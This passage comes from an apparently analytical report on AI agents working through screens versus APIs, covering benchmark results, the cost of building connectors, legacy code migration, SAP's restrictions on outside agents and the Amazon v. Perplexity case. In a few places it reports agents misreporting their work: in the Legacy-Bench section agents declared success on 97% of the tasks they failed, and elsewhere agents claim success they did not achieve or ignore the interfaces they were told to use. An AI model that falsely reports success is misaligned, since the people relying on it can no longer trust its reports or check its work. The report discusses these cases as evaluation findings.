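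Aggarwal and Welleck cite two other studies as evidence that the gap has been closing. In their own *Programming with Pixels* (2025), on software development, agents that used only the screen did worse than agents with some API help, but the difference shrank with each generation of Claude. In ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, the strongest agents did at least as well using the screen as using an API. The OSWorld-MCP results fit this trend, since the best screen users there had the least to gain from tools.

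### Short tasks and long ones

OSWorld tests agents on tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a program's settings, which take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the benchmark's team has confirmed. Among single models that used only the screen, the best score was 43.9% in July 2025 and 62.9% that October. In April 2026 such models passed the human score of 72.4%, and in August Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0%. The top agent of any kind, which could also run code, scored 90.2%, only about four points higher.

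Newer models score near the maximum on the test. Aggarwal and colleagues report 91.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at about two minutes per task, roughly as fast as a person. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini $0.11. These scores come from a sample of 50 tasks and include credit for partly finished work, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 72.4% figure.

Agents are much further from finishing long jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using an old web portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order in email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through.

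The benchmark checks an average of 27 details in the final result of each task and produces two scores. The partial score gives credit for the details that are right, while the strict score counts a task only if every detail is right. An agent that files the expense claim with the wrong amount could get most of the partial credit, but the employer would still have a false claim. The strict score is the relevant one for work that nobody will check.

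Steel.dev, a website that tracks such benchmarks, listed these results in late November 2026.

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on tasks that need no internet |
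| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, on tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |

Differences in tasks and grading make close rankings meaningless, but scores have clearly risen quickly since June, when Opus 4.8 had the highest strict score at 20.6%. A higher partial score doesn't always mean more finished work. Sai is six points ahead of Muse Spark on partial score but about four points behind on strict score.

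Speed is no longer the main problem on these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for OpenAI's previous model and well below the human median. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes and $7.39 per task for GPT-6 Astra, using a different setup and a smaller selection of tasks.

Unfinished work makes the price less attractive than it looks. Simular reports $15.70 per task for Sai. At a strict score of 28.25%, each fully correct result costs

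$15.70 / 0.2825 ≈ $56

An employee paid $30 an hour would cost about $48 for 1.6 hours. The agent costs far less per attempt but slightly more per correct result, and someone still has to check which results are correct.

#### How much of this is the screen's fault?

Most of these scores measure how well agents work through the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds a command line, notes that the main official results typically rely on screen actions alone. Some of the failures might therefore disappear if the agents also had a machine interface.

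*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most of the agents' failures to forgetting conditions they had been given, missing new messages, guessing when they should have asked and skipping the final check. The agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but they spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. An agent using an API could still forget, for example, that a hotel bill needs a manager's signature.

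Unreliable models also seem to be unreliable whether they use the screen or a machine interface, although the screen gives them more steps where they can make mistakes. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of professional desktop work, had the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 repeat the same tasks and found that it often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. GPT-4o was just as inconsistent in the τ-bench shop, where it had a machine interface for everything.

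### What is left of the strong version?

Agents can complete most short office tasks using only the screen, about as fast as people and often for less than a dollar, so the strong claim that agents can't work without a machine interface is wrong for these tasks. The evidence on long tasks is weaker, but it suggests that memory and checking are larger obstacles than lacking a machine interface.

A claim about deployment is harder to settle with benchmarks. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 are copies that the researchers host themselves, partly because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. A company's own software may present the same obstacles. The growth in downloads of tools for operating a browser or a whole computer suggests real use, but download counts don't measure how much of that use is routine work in systems without an API. Evidence of such work would refute the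 strong version.

None of this evidence contradicts the moderate version of the claim. Every agent in these experiments had a screen or a machine interface to work with, so the experiments did not test what happens at level 0 or 1.

### What a machine interface still buys

A machine interface usually saves time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 456 seconds using the screen and 254 using the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved much less time, averaging 245 seconds with the screen and 209 with the command line. These figures may overstate the saving, because the command-line agents failed more often and a failed run can end early.

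A machine interface also makes long procedures less likely to fail. An agent that calls a function doesn't depend on a button staying in the same place. In Yan and colleagues' test, the success rate fell by 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest tasks when agents used the screen, but by only 23 when they used MCP tools.

A screen can reveal mistakes that a machine interface hides. Fan and colleagues give the example of a find-and-replace tool that reports success after replacing nothing. An agent that trusts the message will carry on, though it could catch the error by looking at the document, where the old words still appear.

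Clear records are perhaps the most underrated advantage of a machine interface. A log of tool calls might contain "create refund", an order number and "$40". If an agent makes the same refund through the screen, the log contains a list of clicks at certain positions, and an auditor has to match them with screenshots to work out what happened. Because Alier Forment and colleagues recorded the name of every tool call, they could see that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use.

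Even a good log records only what an agent requested. In one run by Alier Forment and colleagues, a wrong setting made GitHub refuse every request from the MCP server. From outside, the run looked like an ordinary, partly successful attempt, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the setting. An agent's own report isn't a safe guide either, since an agent that wrongly believes it succeeded writes the same thing as one that did succeed. The researchers therefore judged every run by inspecting what was on GitHub afterward. A business can check results the same way when its agent uses a screen.

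Whether these advantages justify building a machine interface depends largely on how often the task comes up. In Reflex's test the screen used 539,000 more tokens than the API. At $10 per million, the price OpenAI charges for text sent to GPT-6 Astra, that is about $5.39 per run, ignoring discounts for repeated text. If a connector costs $5,000 to build, it pays for itself after

$5,000 / $5.39 ≈ 930 runs

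A business that does the task ten times a day recovers the money spent on building a connector in about three months. One that does it once a week needs almost 18 years and should let the agent use the screen. If tokens became ten times cheaper, even the busy firm would need two and a half years. In the adoption rule, using the screen avoids much of *c*, the expense of preparing the firm's systems, but raises the cost of every run. Cheaper and better models reduce that running cost, which makes a connector less worthwhile unless the firm needs the records or can't tolerate the mistakes.

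## Can agents build the missing interfaces themselves?

If an agent can write a connector for $50 instead of $5,000, the connector pays for itself after about ten runs rather than 930, so it is worth building even for a firm that does the task once a week.

The main reason to expect AI to spread differently from electricity is that a better language model, unlike a better motor, can do more of the complementary work, such as writing connectors, translating old programs, copying paper forms into a database, cleaning up inconsistent records or answering the telephone. Suppose a plumber takes bookings by phone and writes them in a paper diary. An agent that answers the calls and enters each booking in an online calendar moves the bookings from level 0 to level 3, and the plumber has to change very little.

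But the plumber also knows things callers don't mention, such as which customers pay late and which jobs always overrun. Somebody still has to tell the agent these things, decide what it may do and check that the new arrangement works. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the other part of the preparation, writing software.

### Generating connectors automatically

Many business systems already have an ordinary API, and turning one into tools for agents is largely routine. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates an MCP server from an API's specification, a file listing each operation and how to call it. The researchers ran the program on 77 APIs, and 76% of the 2,190 resulting tool calls they tried completed without an error.

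In 15 of the 18 APIs with any failures, all or most of the sampled tools failed, usually because the specification left out or misdescribed something that every call needed, such as how to log in. All 151 calls to Stripe failed for this reason and worked once the login details were corrected. When a language model repaired the specifications using the vendors' documentation, the overall success rate rose to 94.2%. But where the documentation didn't give a server's address, the model filled in a placeholder instead of leaving the fault unrepaired.

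A call can complete without an error and still do the wrong thing, so 94.2% is an upper limit on the share of calls that worked correctly. The method also needs an existing API, so it can't help with a system that has only a screen. For firms at level 3, it makes the last step of connecting an agent very cheap.

### Old code

The oldest systems are often the hardest to open to agents. Banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* reports that more than 40% of online banking systems rely on COBOL, and that models have less COBOL to learn from than code in modern languages. In *Pegasystems-AWS Alliance Targets Legacy Code Conversion, Business Transformation*, Whiting (2026) quotes Omri Kessel of Amazon Web Services, who says that customers want to use AI on their business processes but their old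 systems prevent it. His company sells tools for converting such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

Some of the clearest time savings come from documenting old code. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports that analyzing 3.4 million lines of old business code was about 3.2 times faster with a language model. *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (IBM, 2026) reports a tenfold speedup for a Croatian public IT provider with undocumented jobs from the early 1990s, but IBM sells the tool the provider used.

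Translation is harder, because the new program has to keep behavior that nobody wrote down. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code translate 12 features of a system for running shopping malls. The system is over two decades old and written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. The agent had one attempt at each feature, without human correction, and finished all 12 in 59 minutes for $50.29. An engineer who maintains the old system had listed 331 business rules and database operations in it, and 70% of them worked the same way in the new version.

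| Complexity of the feature | Rules and operations preserved | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (6 features) | 92% | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
| Medium (4 features) | 81% | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| High (2 features) | 47% | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 |

Only six of the 100 faults were rules or operations the agent had written incorrectly. The rest were omissions, often of a whole neighboring function. For example, the old system emails a manager when a purchase needs approval and holds the request until the manager responds. The new version saved the request but never sent the email, so it would have run smoothly without a financial control. Alves and colleagues reported what the agent's work cost, but they didn't time anyone doing the same work by hand, so the saving is unknown. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, is also several versions old, and an engineer would normally send the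 work back for corrections.

Newer models still rarely reproduce a whole program. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has models rewrite existing programs in another language and uses hidden tests to compare the behavior of the two versions. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, passing 69.8% of the tests at about $76 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 65.1% at $6.51 per task. But only one model, Claude Fable 5, had reproduced any command-line program completely, and it did so in six of 120 attempts. At these prices, computing costs little compared with an engineer's salary, so most of the money will go to finding and fixing the remaining differences.

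Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes an example of this work. Mistral, a French AI company, converted 40,000 of 300,000 lines of Fortran, an old scientific programming language, for a European energy company. First it built a test that compared the numbers from the old and new programs at many intermediate points. More than a hundred agents then documented the old code, partly from scattered PDFs. When Mistral let agents translate on their own for a week, the result worked but was as hard to maintain as the original. A team of specialized agents wrote better code but got stuck on bugs. In the end, one person ran the agents module by module, the client's engineers approved each design, and human reviewers checked the code. Mistral doesn't report the cost or how much time these people spent.

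Large conversion projects could still disappoint. *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail* (Davison, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects more than 70% of mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 to miss their intended benefits, because firms overestimate AI tools. This forecast has yet to be tested. Thomas (2026) argues in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is a different job from modernizing the platform it runs on. The distinction is sound, though Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells mainframes.

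It also matters less for agents than for mainframes, since a firm can let an agent use an old system without replacing it. The firm can leave the old program running and add a small interface for the few functions the agent needs, much as many mainframe sites put new applications on servers and left the old ones alone.

### Reviewing and accepting the changes

Even when agents write good code, its owners have to accept it. At Google, three developers made 595 code changes across 39 migrations in twelve months, and a language model wrote about three-quarters of the changes. *SDAD* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that the work took about half as long as earlier manual work. In another Google project, described in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), a model converted 5,359 test files in three months. Engineers accepted about 87% of the code without changes,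 and their review was the main bottleneck.

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software, ran into the same limit on a larger scale. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, describe a system that proposed 2,333 changes to move projects onto newer tools. The model took an average of 48 seconds per project written in C++ and about seven minutes per project in Python. The team that built the system estimates that a person would need one to two days for each.

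At least two months after receiving the changes, the teams that owned the projects had accepted 729, rejected 229 and made no decision on 1,375. The builders estimate that the accepted changes saved over 1,400 working days of manual effort, before subtracting the time people spent building the system and reviewing its output.

Owners accepted 34% of the C++ changes but only 11% of the Python ones. Before proposing a C++ change, the system built the project and ran its tests, so owners received changes that already worked. In Python, a change that uses the wrong one of several similar packages can pass every early check and fail only in actual use, so the owner bears the risk. The C++ projects were also more alike, and an engineer helped part-time with their reviews, so better testing may explain only part of the difference.

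Bloomberg's figures probably overstate how slowly a team would accept an interface it wanted. Neither migration had a deadline, and most owners had little to gain from acting quickly. Some of the rejected work was still useful. In 34 of 51 Python projects where the owners had turned down a change, they later made the move themselves, and in 14 of those they reused most of the proposed code.

### Can people without coding training direct the work?

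If directing agents required a programmer, firms without one would still have to hire one to build interfaces. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used Claude to infer from each session the user's occupation, their expertise in the task and whether they got what they wanted. It counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation.

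In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both figures are low because the standard is strict. The two groups reached at least partial success almost equally often, at 89% and 88%.

Knowing the subject made a bigger difference. Novices at a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets the month-end wrong. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

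So a firm still needs someone who understands the process, but it may no longer need a programmer for every connector. That could help the small-town businesses that fell behind on electronic commerce because they couldn't easily hire technical help.

However, the study can't show that these people built working interfaces, because Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone used the code afterward. People also choose their own tasks, and a lawyer's script for checking contracts may be simpler than an engineer's typical job. A script on one person's laptop falls far short of a connector that can change the payroll. Claude's judgments of who was an expert may also be partly circular, since a user whose session goes well is less likely to look confused.

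### Software makers are opening their products

Most firms will get more of their interfaces from software vendors than from their own agents. In April 2026, Salesforce, whose software tracks customers and sales, announced Headless 360, which lets agents use its main functions directly, without going through a screen. Zapier has spent over a decade breaking business software into actions, such as "add a row to this spreadsheet", that customers can chain. Axios reports that agents can now create and run these chains themselves. Wade Foster, Zapier's chief executive, expects agents to become the main users of software. Microsoft makes a similar prediction but expects people to still use screens to review what agents have done.

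Those are product announcements and executives' expectations, which don't show how much work agents do through the new interfaces. Cisco is even further from showing results. The networking company has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its old code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

The spread of MCP is easier to measure, but the largest counts are misleading. Mastouri and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, cite a survey of six public registries that found 17,630 entries, of which only 8,401 were valid projects. Some of those valid projects may also have no users.

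Official MCP servers also leave out most of what the underlying software can do. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 servers with the vendors' own APIs in 2025 and found that the median server offered 19% of the operations. The share was 68% for small APIs and 6% for those with more than 300 operations. The workplace chat service Slack had over 200 operations in its API but eight tools in its server. Vendors favored tools that look things up over tools that delete or change them, and seldom exposed settings or permissions.

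That may be sensible, because models choose tools less well when they have too many, and mistakes in permissions are dangerous. But an agent may still be unable to do what a customer needs in a product that "supports MCP". A generated connector could cover the missing operations in minutes, though the customer would still have to decide whether to let an agent use them.

### What agents can't build

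Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. An agent can read every line of a purchasing program without learning that the warehouse manager ignores the official limit in December. But some knowledge that seems private is in records. At Bloomberg, the code didn't show which scripts anyone still ran or which software versions they depended on, but logs from live systems did. Corchero and colleagues came to consider those logs essential for the Python work, although they didn't test the system with and without them. Agents can also interview staff and write down the answers, but the hardest rules to recover are exceptions that people remember only when one comes up.

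Deciding who may act is even less of a software problem. An agent can write a connector to the payments system in an hour, but a finance director has to decide whether the agent may pay invoices, up to what amount, and who is responsible for a wrong payment. In a large firm, departments may also disagree about whose records are correct. Better models can draft the policy, but somebody with authority still has to accept the risk.

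Agents can write tests, but an agent that has misunderstood the task can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test. In Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, a benchmark of work in old programming languages, agents declared success in 97% of the tasks they failed. Factory sells coding agents, and the exact rate is dated because the models were from early 2026, but the danger remains wherever an agent grades its own work. Bloomberg let the model write more of the code as models improved but kept the checks in ordinary software with fixed rules.

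People can check a translated program by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. A process that has never been on a computer has no old program to compare against. If an agent builds a plumber's first booking system, only the plumber can judge whether it handles an emergency call properly.

Physical work needs equipment. An agent can write the software for a camera that counts stock, but somebody has to buy the camera and mount it in view of the shelves. Robots also spread more slowly than software. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly 9% more than a year earlier, whereas Codex's users grew more than fivefold in six months. Most industrial robots do a narrow set of jobs in places built around them, so an agent could send far fewer than 4.7 million to fetch a lamp from a storeroom.

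An agent can instead hire a person to do the physical step. Ordinary software already directs people on a large scale, as when Uber assigns trips to millions of drivers and couriers. This works because the jobs are standard and each worker carries a phone that reports where they are and when they finish. In effect, the phone gives the physical job a machine interface. Uber shows that this arrangement can grow very large, but it isn't evidence that agents use it much. A firm also has to pay a person for every physical step, and that cost doesn't fall as models get cheaper.

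### From a gate to a falling cost

The cost of preparation, *c*, can be split into two parts:

*c* = *b* + *h*

where *b* is the cost of building software and *h* is everything agents can't easily do, including explaining the process, agreeing on permissions, checking results and installing equipment. Suppose a firm faces a cost of $1 million, of which $600,000 is for building. If agents make building 90% cheaper, the total falls to

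$60,000 + $400,000 = $460,000

Even if building were free, the firm would still have to spend $400,000.

In the earlier adoption-threshold example, 21% of firms had adopted by year 10, and cutting preparation costs tenfold raised that to 89%. Cutting every firm's cost to 46% of its former level would raise it to 45%. The 60/40 split is invented, but Google estimates that AI halved the time for code migrations, which suggests a reduction of about this size. Code migration is a favorable case because it is nearly all software work. For the total cost to fall tenfold, *h* would also have to fall a lot.

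For work already on computers, agents seem to be turning the lack of a machine interface from a gate into a quickly falling cost. That removes much of what remained of the strong gating claim. The moderate claim is also less secure than before, because a firm that wants an agent can now use one to put its bookings or paper forms on a computer. In that case, demand for agents leads to digitization. The moderate claim remains plausible for physical work, where a missing sensor or machine can still be a gate for any firm that can't afford one.

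Cheaper code helps a firm only with systems it controls. The firm can write a new interface for its own stock records, but it can't rewrite its bank's website or a supplier's ordering system, and the companies that own those systems may not want agents using them.

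## Who can refuse an agent entry to a digital system?

A system's owner decides who may use it, so even a level 3 system can be closed to agents. Amazon's shop is fully digital, and so is the business software of SAP, a German company that supplies many of the world's largest firms. In 2026 both companies restricted agents made by others, although those agents could already do the work.

The owner of a digital system issues the keys that its API requires, and an agent without a key can't get in. The owner also writes the terms that visitors accept, and can limit the number of requests the system answers or charge for them. Limits and charges usually make access slower or more expensive without blocking it, but they can affect an agent more than a person. If an API accepts 60 requests a minute, an agent that has to read 100,000 invoices one at a time needs about 28 hours, while a clerk looking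 up invoices by hand would never reach the limit.

### SAP's rules for outside agents

SAP's software keeps a company's sales, purchases, stock, wages and accounts in one connected system. On April 27, 2026, SAP published a policy on its APIs. Section 2.2.2 prohibits using them with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). The quoted description is nearly a definition of an AI agent. SAP also forbids customers from getting around the rule with proxies, custom code or impersonation, and it may slow down, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rule.

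A manufacturer that keeps its invoices in SAP may want an agent to find the late ones and chase the customers. SAP lets an ordinary program that fetches new invoices every night use its published APIs, but it doesn't let an agent that chooses its own API calls do so unless the agent takes an endorsed route, even though the invoices belong to the manufacturer. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a chatbot that helps a programmer understand SAP's manuals is unaffected because it never accesses the live system.

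SAP's main argument is about load. In slides on the policy, SAP says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity, with sudden peaks that its older APIs can't absorb. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the user group ASUG, summarizes a June webinar in which Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, said that an agent with too little context often tries one call after another until something works. He said the load in some products grew so sharply that SAP slowed down certain customers to protect others on the same system.

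SAP also cites security. In a sponsored article, it points out that in the week it published the policy, attackers compromised hundreds of software packages, including some that developers use with SAP's products. Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, gave investors a more commercial reason. According to CustomerThink, he said the policy was mainly about SAP's know-how, not customers' data.

Load and security are real problems, but they don't fully explain the rule. Rate limits can deal with load, and the policy provides for them separately. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that Klein described throttling as the answer to mass requests. Identity checks and narrow permissions would deal with much of the security risk, whoever built the route. SAP's wish to protect or sell its know-how better explains why even a slow, well-supervised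 agent has to use a route that SAP chooses.

Many customers objected. DSAG, the user group for German-speaking countries, called the restrictions unacceptable (Färbinger, *SAP API Disruption*, 2026). The research firm Forrester accused SAP of gatekeeping in *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026). If a customer wanted Microsoft's Copilot to read its ledger, Copilot would have to go through one of SAP's Joule agents, and SAP would meter its competitor's traffic.

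Techzine (2026), a technology news site, adds that two models would have to process each request, which costs more and takes longer. A procedure that should run the same way every time would also depend on how Joule interpreted the request. Techzine cites a DSAG survey in which only 3% of SAP's customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those already using AI used Copilot. SAP replied that fewer than 100 organizations took part. If the survey is roughly right, SAP had a reason unrelated to load to steer customers toward Joule.

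The price is harder to plan for than the rule. In May, Forrester noted that SAP was giving away its agent-building tools until the end of 2026 and hadn't published its prices for 2027. Suppose preparing for an agent costs a firm $100,000 once, and the agent then saves $60,000 a year. Once the firm has spent the $100,000, it will pay any yearly fee below $60,000, because giving up the agent would cost it more. At a fee of $55,000, the firm keeps $5,000 a year and needs 20 years to recover the $100,000. A firm that foresees this may never start preparing, even if SAP doesn't intend to charge that much. Forrester advises firms to write a price ceiling into every contract renewed in 2026.

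SAP's customers have some reason to worry. In 2017 a British court sided with SAP in a claim for more than £54 million against the drinks company Diageo, whose Salesforce users had reached SAP data indirectly.

Two other software companies instead opened their systems to outside agents that spring. Salesforce announced Headless 360, and in May ServiceNow, whose software handles requests and approvals inside companies, opened its workflows to any agent through Action Fabric. In both systems an outside agent can trigger a fixed procedure directly, so the steps don't vary from one run to the next.

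The contrast is less sharp than Techzine's phrase "complete openness" suggests. In 2025 Salesforce tightened the terms of Slack, which it also owns, to keep outside AI tools from indexing messages, according to CustomerThink. A company can give agents access to the products it wants them to use while restricting those whose data rivals want.

SAP has since loosened its position, at least in practice. In May, its chief customer officer told Techzine that agents had to go through Joule. By the end of June, customers could also use SAP's new MCP Gateway, which turns existing APIs into tools and gives each agent its own credentials, or connect other companies' MCP servers at their own risk. SAP said it would talk to customers before restricting them, and the only interface it had prohibited outright was an internal one that some customers used to copy data in bulk. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform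 and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that in October SAP's technology chief called all this an open strategy.

So an outside agent can now get into SAP's systems by several routes. But the April clause lets SAP decide what it endorses, and the routes are new. By the end of June, about 20 customers had tried the gateway, all in a trial version.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

SAP's customers have a contract with SAP and can bargain over it. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about an agent that enters Amazon's site on a shopper's behalf, and the two companies have no agreement.

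Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorize the company's AI products to use its shop, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of the case, *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on its public pages, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither, because it worked inside customers' password-protected accounts and Amazon couldn't tell it from a person.

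Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet's agent from Amazon accounts while the case went on. The court thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking.

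The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. A three-judge panel vacated the order on August 4.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer. Rijo (2026) explains their reasoning in detail in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

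1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organization. Comet's agent is a tool, so it can't be the one accessing Amazon.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. The judges took this from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 decision of the Supreme Court.
3. The browser on the shopper's own machine requests every page from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's.
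4. The shopper is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent's help.

The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly. Under Amazon's reading, shoppers might commit a crime just by using an agent. Amazon's claim under a similar California law also failed, because that law too requires that a person cause the access.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which is open to objection. A shopper may type only "buy a lamp for under $40", and Perplexity's model then generates the steps to do it. If a Perplexity clerk looked at the same screenshots and sent the same instructions, most people would say that Perplexity was using the site. Perplexity instead drew a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card number at the checkout without making Apple the shopper. The judges held only that receiving screenshots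 and sending instructions doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers, and they didn't choose between such comparisons.

The decision is also narrow. Comet runs on the shopper's machine, but some agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, work in a browser on their developer's servers, so the developer's computers contact the website directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a court may treat these agents differently. Another firm, ZwillGen, notes that the judges did not decide whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer counts as the one accessing the website.

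Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

Losing the injunction didn't oblige Amazon to let agents in. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, highlights how much the judges set aside, and a footnote in their opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Breaking a website's terms can be a breach of contract even if it isn't hacking. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ Labs from copying public profiles, but then won on its user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with $500,000 in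 damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The contract argument is incomplete in Perplexity's case. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon wrote its rules on agents for the users who deploy them, and Perplexity is a third party. Amazon could enforce the rules against its own customers, but few shops would want to do that. Other claims might apply to Perplexity directly. In a comment on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets, although the brokers seem to have operated the software.

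On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August decision depends on what those servers do, so new evidence about them could change the result even if the law stays the same.

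Amazon doesn't need a court to block an agent, though. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop there got a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have another way to recognize it. It's unclear how reliable such methods are. CustomerThink argues that SAP can't reliably tell agents from people by their traffic. If shops have the same problem, their blocks will stop some agents and miss others.

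### Why a shop might prefer human visitors

Amazon earns money when people look at its pages. It sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, much of it to sellers who wanted their products near the top of search results. A person looking for a lamp sees those listings, while an agent told to find the cheapest well-reviewed lamp can ignore them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. A company that sells only its own lamps has less to lose and may welcome any agent that buys one.

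Amazon gives other reasons for blocking Muse, including that the agent seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon could be sincerely concerned about login details and still be protecting its advertising.

Amazon's own products suggest that it objects to agents it doesn't control more than to shopping agents in general. By late 2025 it had a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was talking to possible partners about outside agents. An Amazon spokesperson compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, but by that standard other shops should be able to refuse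 "Buy For Me".

If most platforms act like this, the market for agents could become a set of walled gardens, in which a few large companies give agents away but let them deal only with approved partners, much as app stores do with software. Meta took a step in this direction in March 2025, when it offered businesses free service agents that only people on Meta's own platforms could reach. The operator of a closed market can screen out frauds, help people find businesses and compensate users when an agent makes a mistake. But it can also take a large share of the profits, and people might end up with separate agents for work and home that can't coordinate.

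In an open market, any customer's agent could deal with any business's agent, just as any browser can open any public website. Someone planning a wedding could have an agent describe it to fifty caterers and compare their offers, with no platform in between. This would threaten companies that earn money by connecting buyers and sellers, although people might still pay them to settle disputes or vouch for a seller. But somebody would have to develop shared standards and ways for agents to find and trust each other. Advertising might also survive, since whoever ran the main directory of agents could sell the top places.

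Both outcomes are predictions, and in 2026 some companies are admitting outside agents while others are restricting them. Differences in what they sell explain part of this. Salesforce and ServiceNow charge businesses for software, so they can earn money whether a person or an agent uses it, while Amazon earns part of its money from shoppers' attention. SAP also charges for software, but it has restricted outside agents. Forrester's explanation is that SAP's own agents were losing to Microsoft's, which is plausible but comes from outside the company.

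### When the law requires access: open banking in Britain

Governments can take the decision to refuse entry away from a system's owner. British banks computerized their accounts decades before outsiders could easily use those accounts. A budgeting app that needed a customer's transactions often had to ask for the customer's bank password, log in and copy the figures off the page. Comet reaches Amazon in much the same way, through the customer's login.

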